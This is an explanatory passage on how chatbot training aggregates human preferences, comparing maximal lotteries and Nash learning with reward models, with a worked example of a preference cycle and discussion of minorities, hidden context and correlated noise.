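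Giving up the single reward also has drawbacks. A reward model can pick the best of 64 responses by computing 64 scores, but comparing every pair takes 2,016 comparisons. Training also becomes a game against a changing opponent, because developers usually generate the opponent's responses from versions of the chatbot itself.

The results can be hard to justify, too. Suppose a beats b 80% of the time, b beats c 60% of the time and c beats a 60% of the time. The maximal lottery gives c a probability of 60% and the other two 20% each, although a has the highest average win rate. c gets the most because it is the only response that beats a more than half the time. Near-duplicates also remain a problem. According to Halpern and colleagues, exact copies don't affect a maximal lottery, but approximate ones can, however close they are to the original.

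These methods also don't protect minorities. A maximal lottery gives all of the probability to a response that 51% of people prefer to every alternative. In the Pell Grant example, Nash learning would leave out the information just as standard training does, because both use only the 80 to 20 vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from pairwise comparisons if hidden context affects those comparisons.

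Another option is to keep one average utility per response but allow the noise to be correlated, so that a person who likes one response more than average tends to like similar responses more too. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that no number of pairwise votes can reveal these correlations, but choices from larger sets, such as "dog", "cat" and "feline", can. A reward model that doesn't assume Luce's axiom therefore needs data from larger sets, even though the same data skews a model that does assume it.
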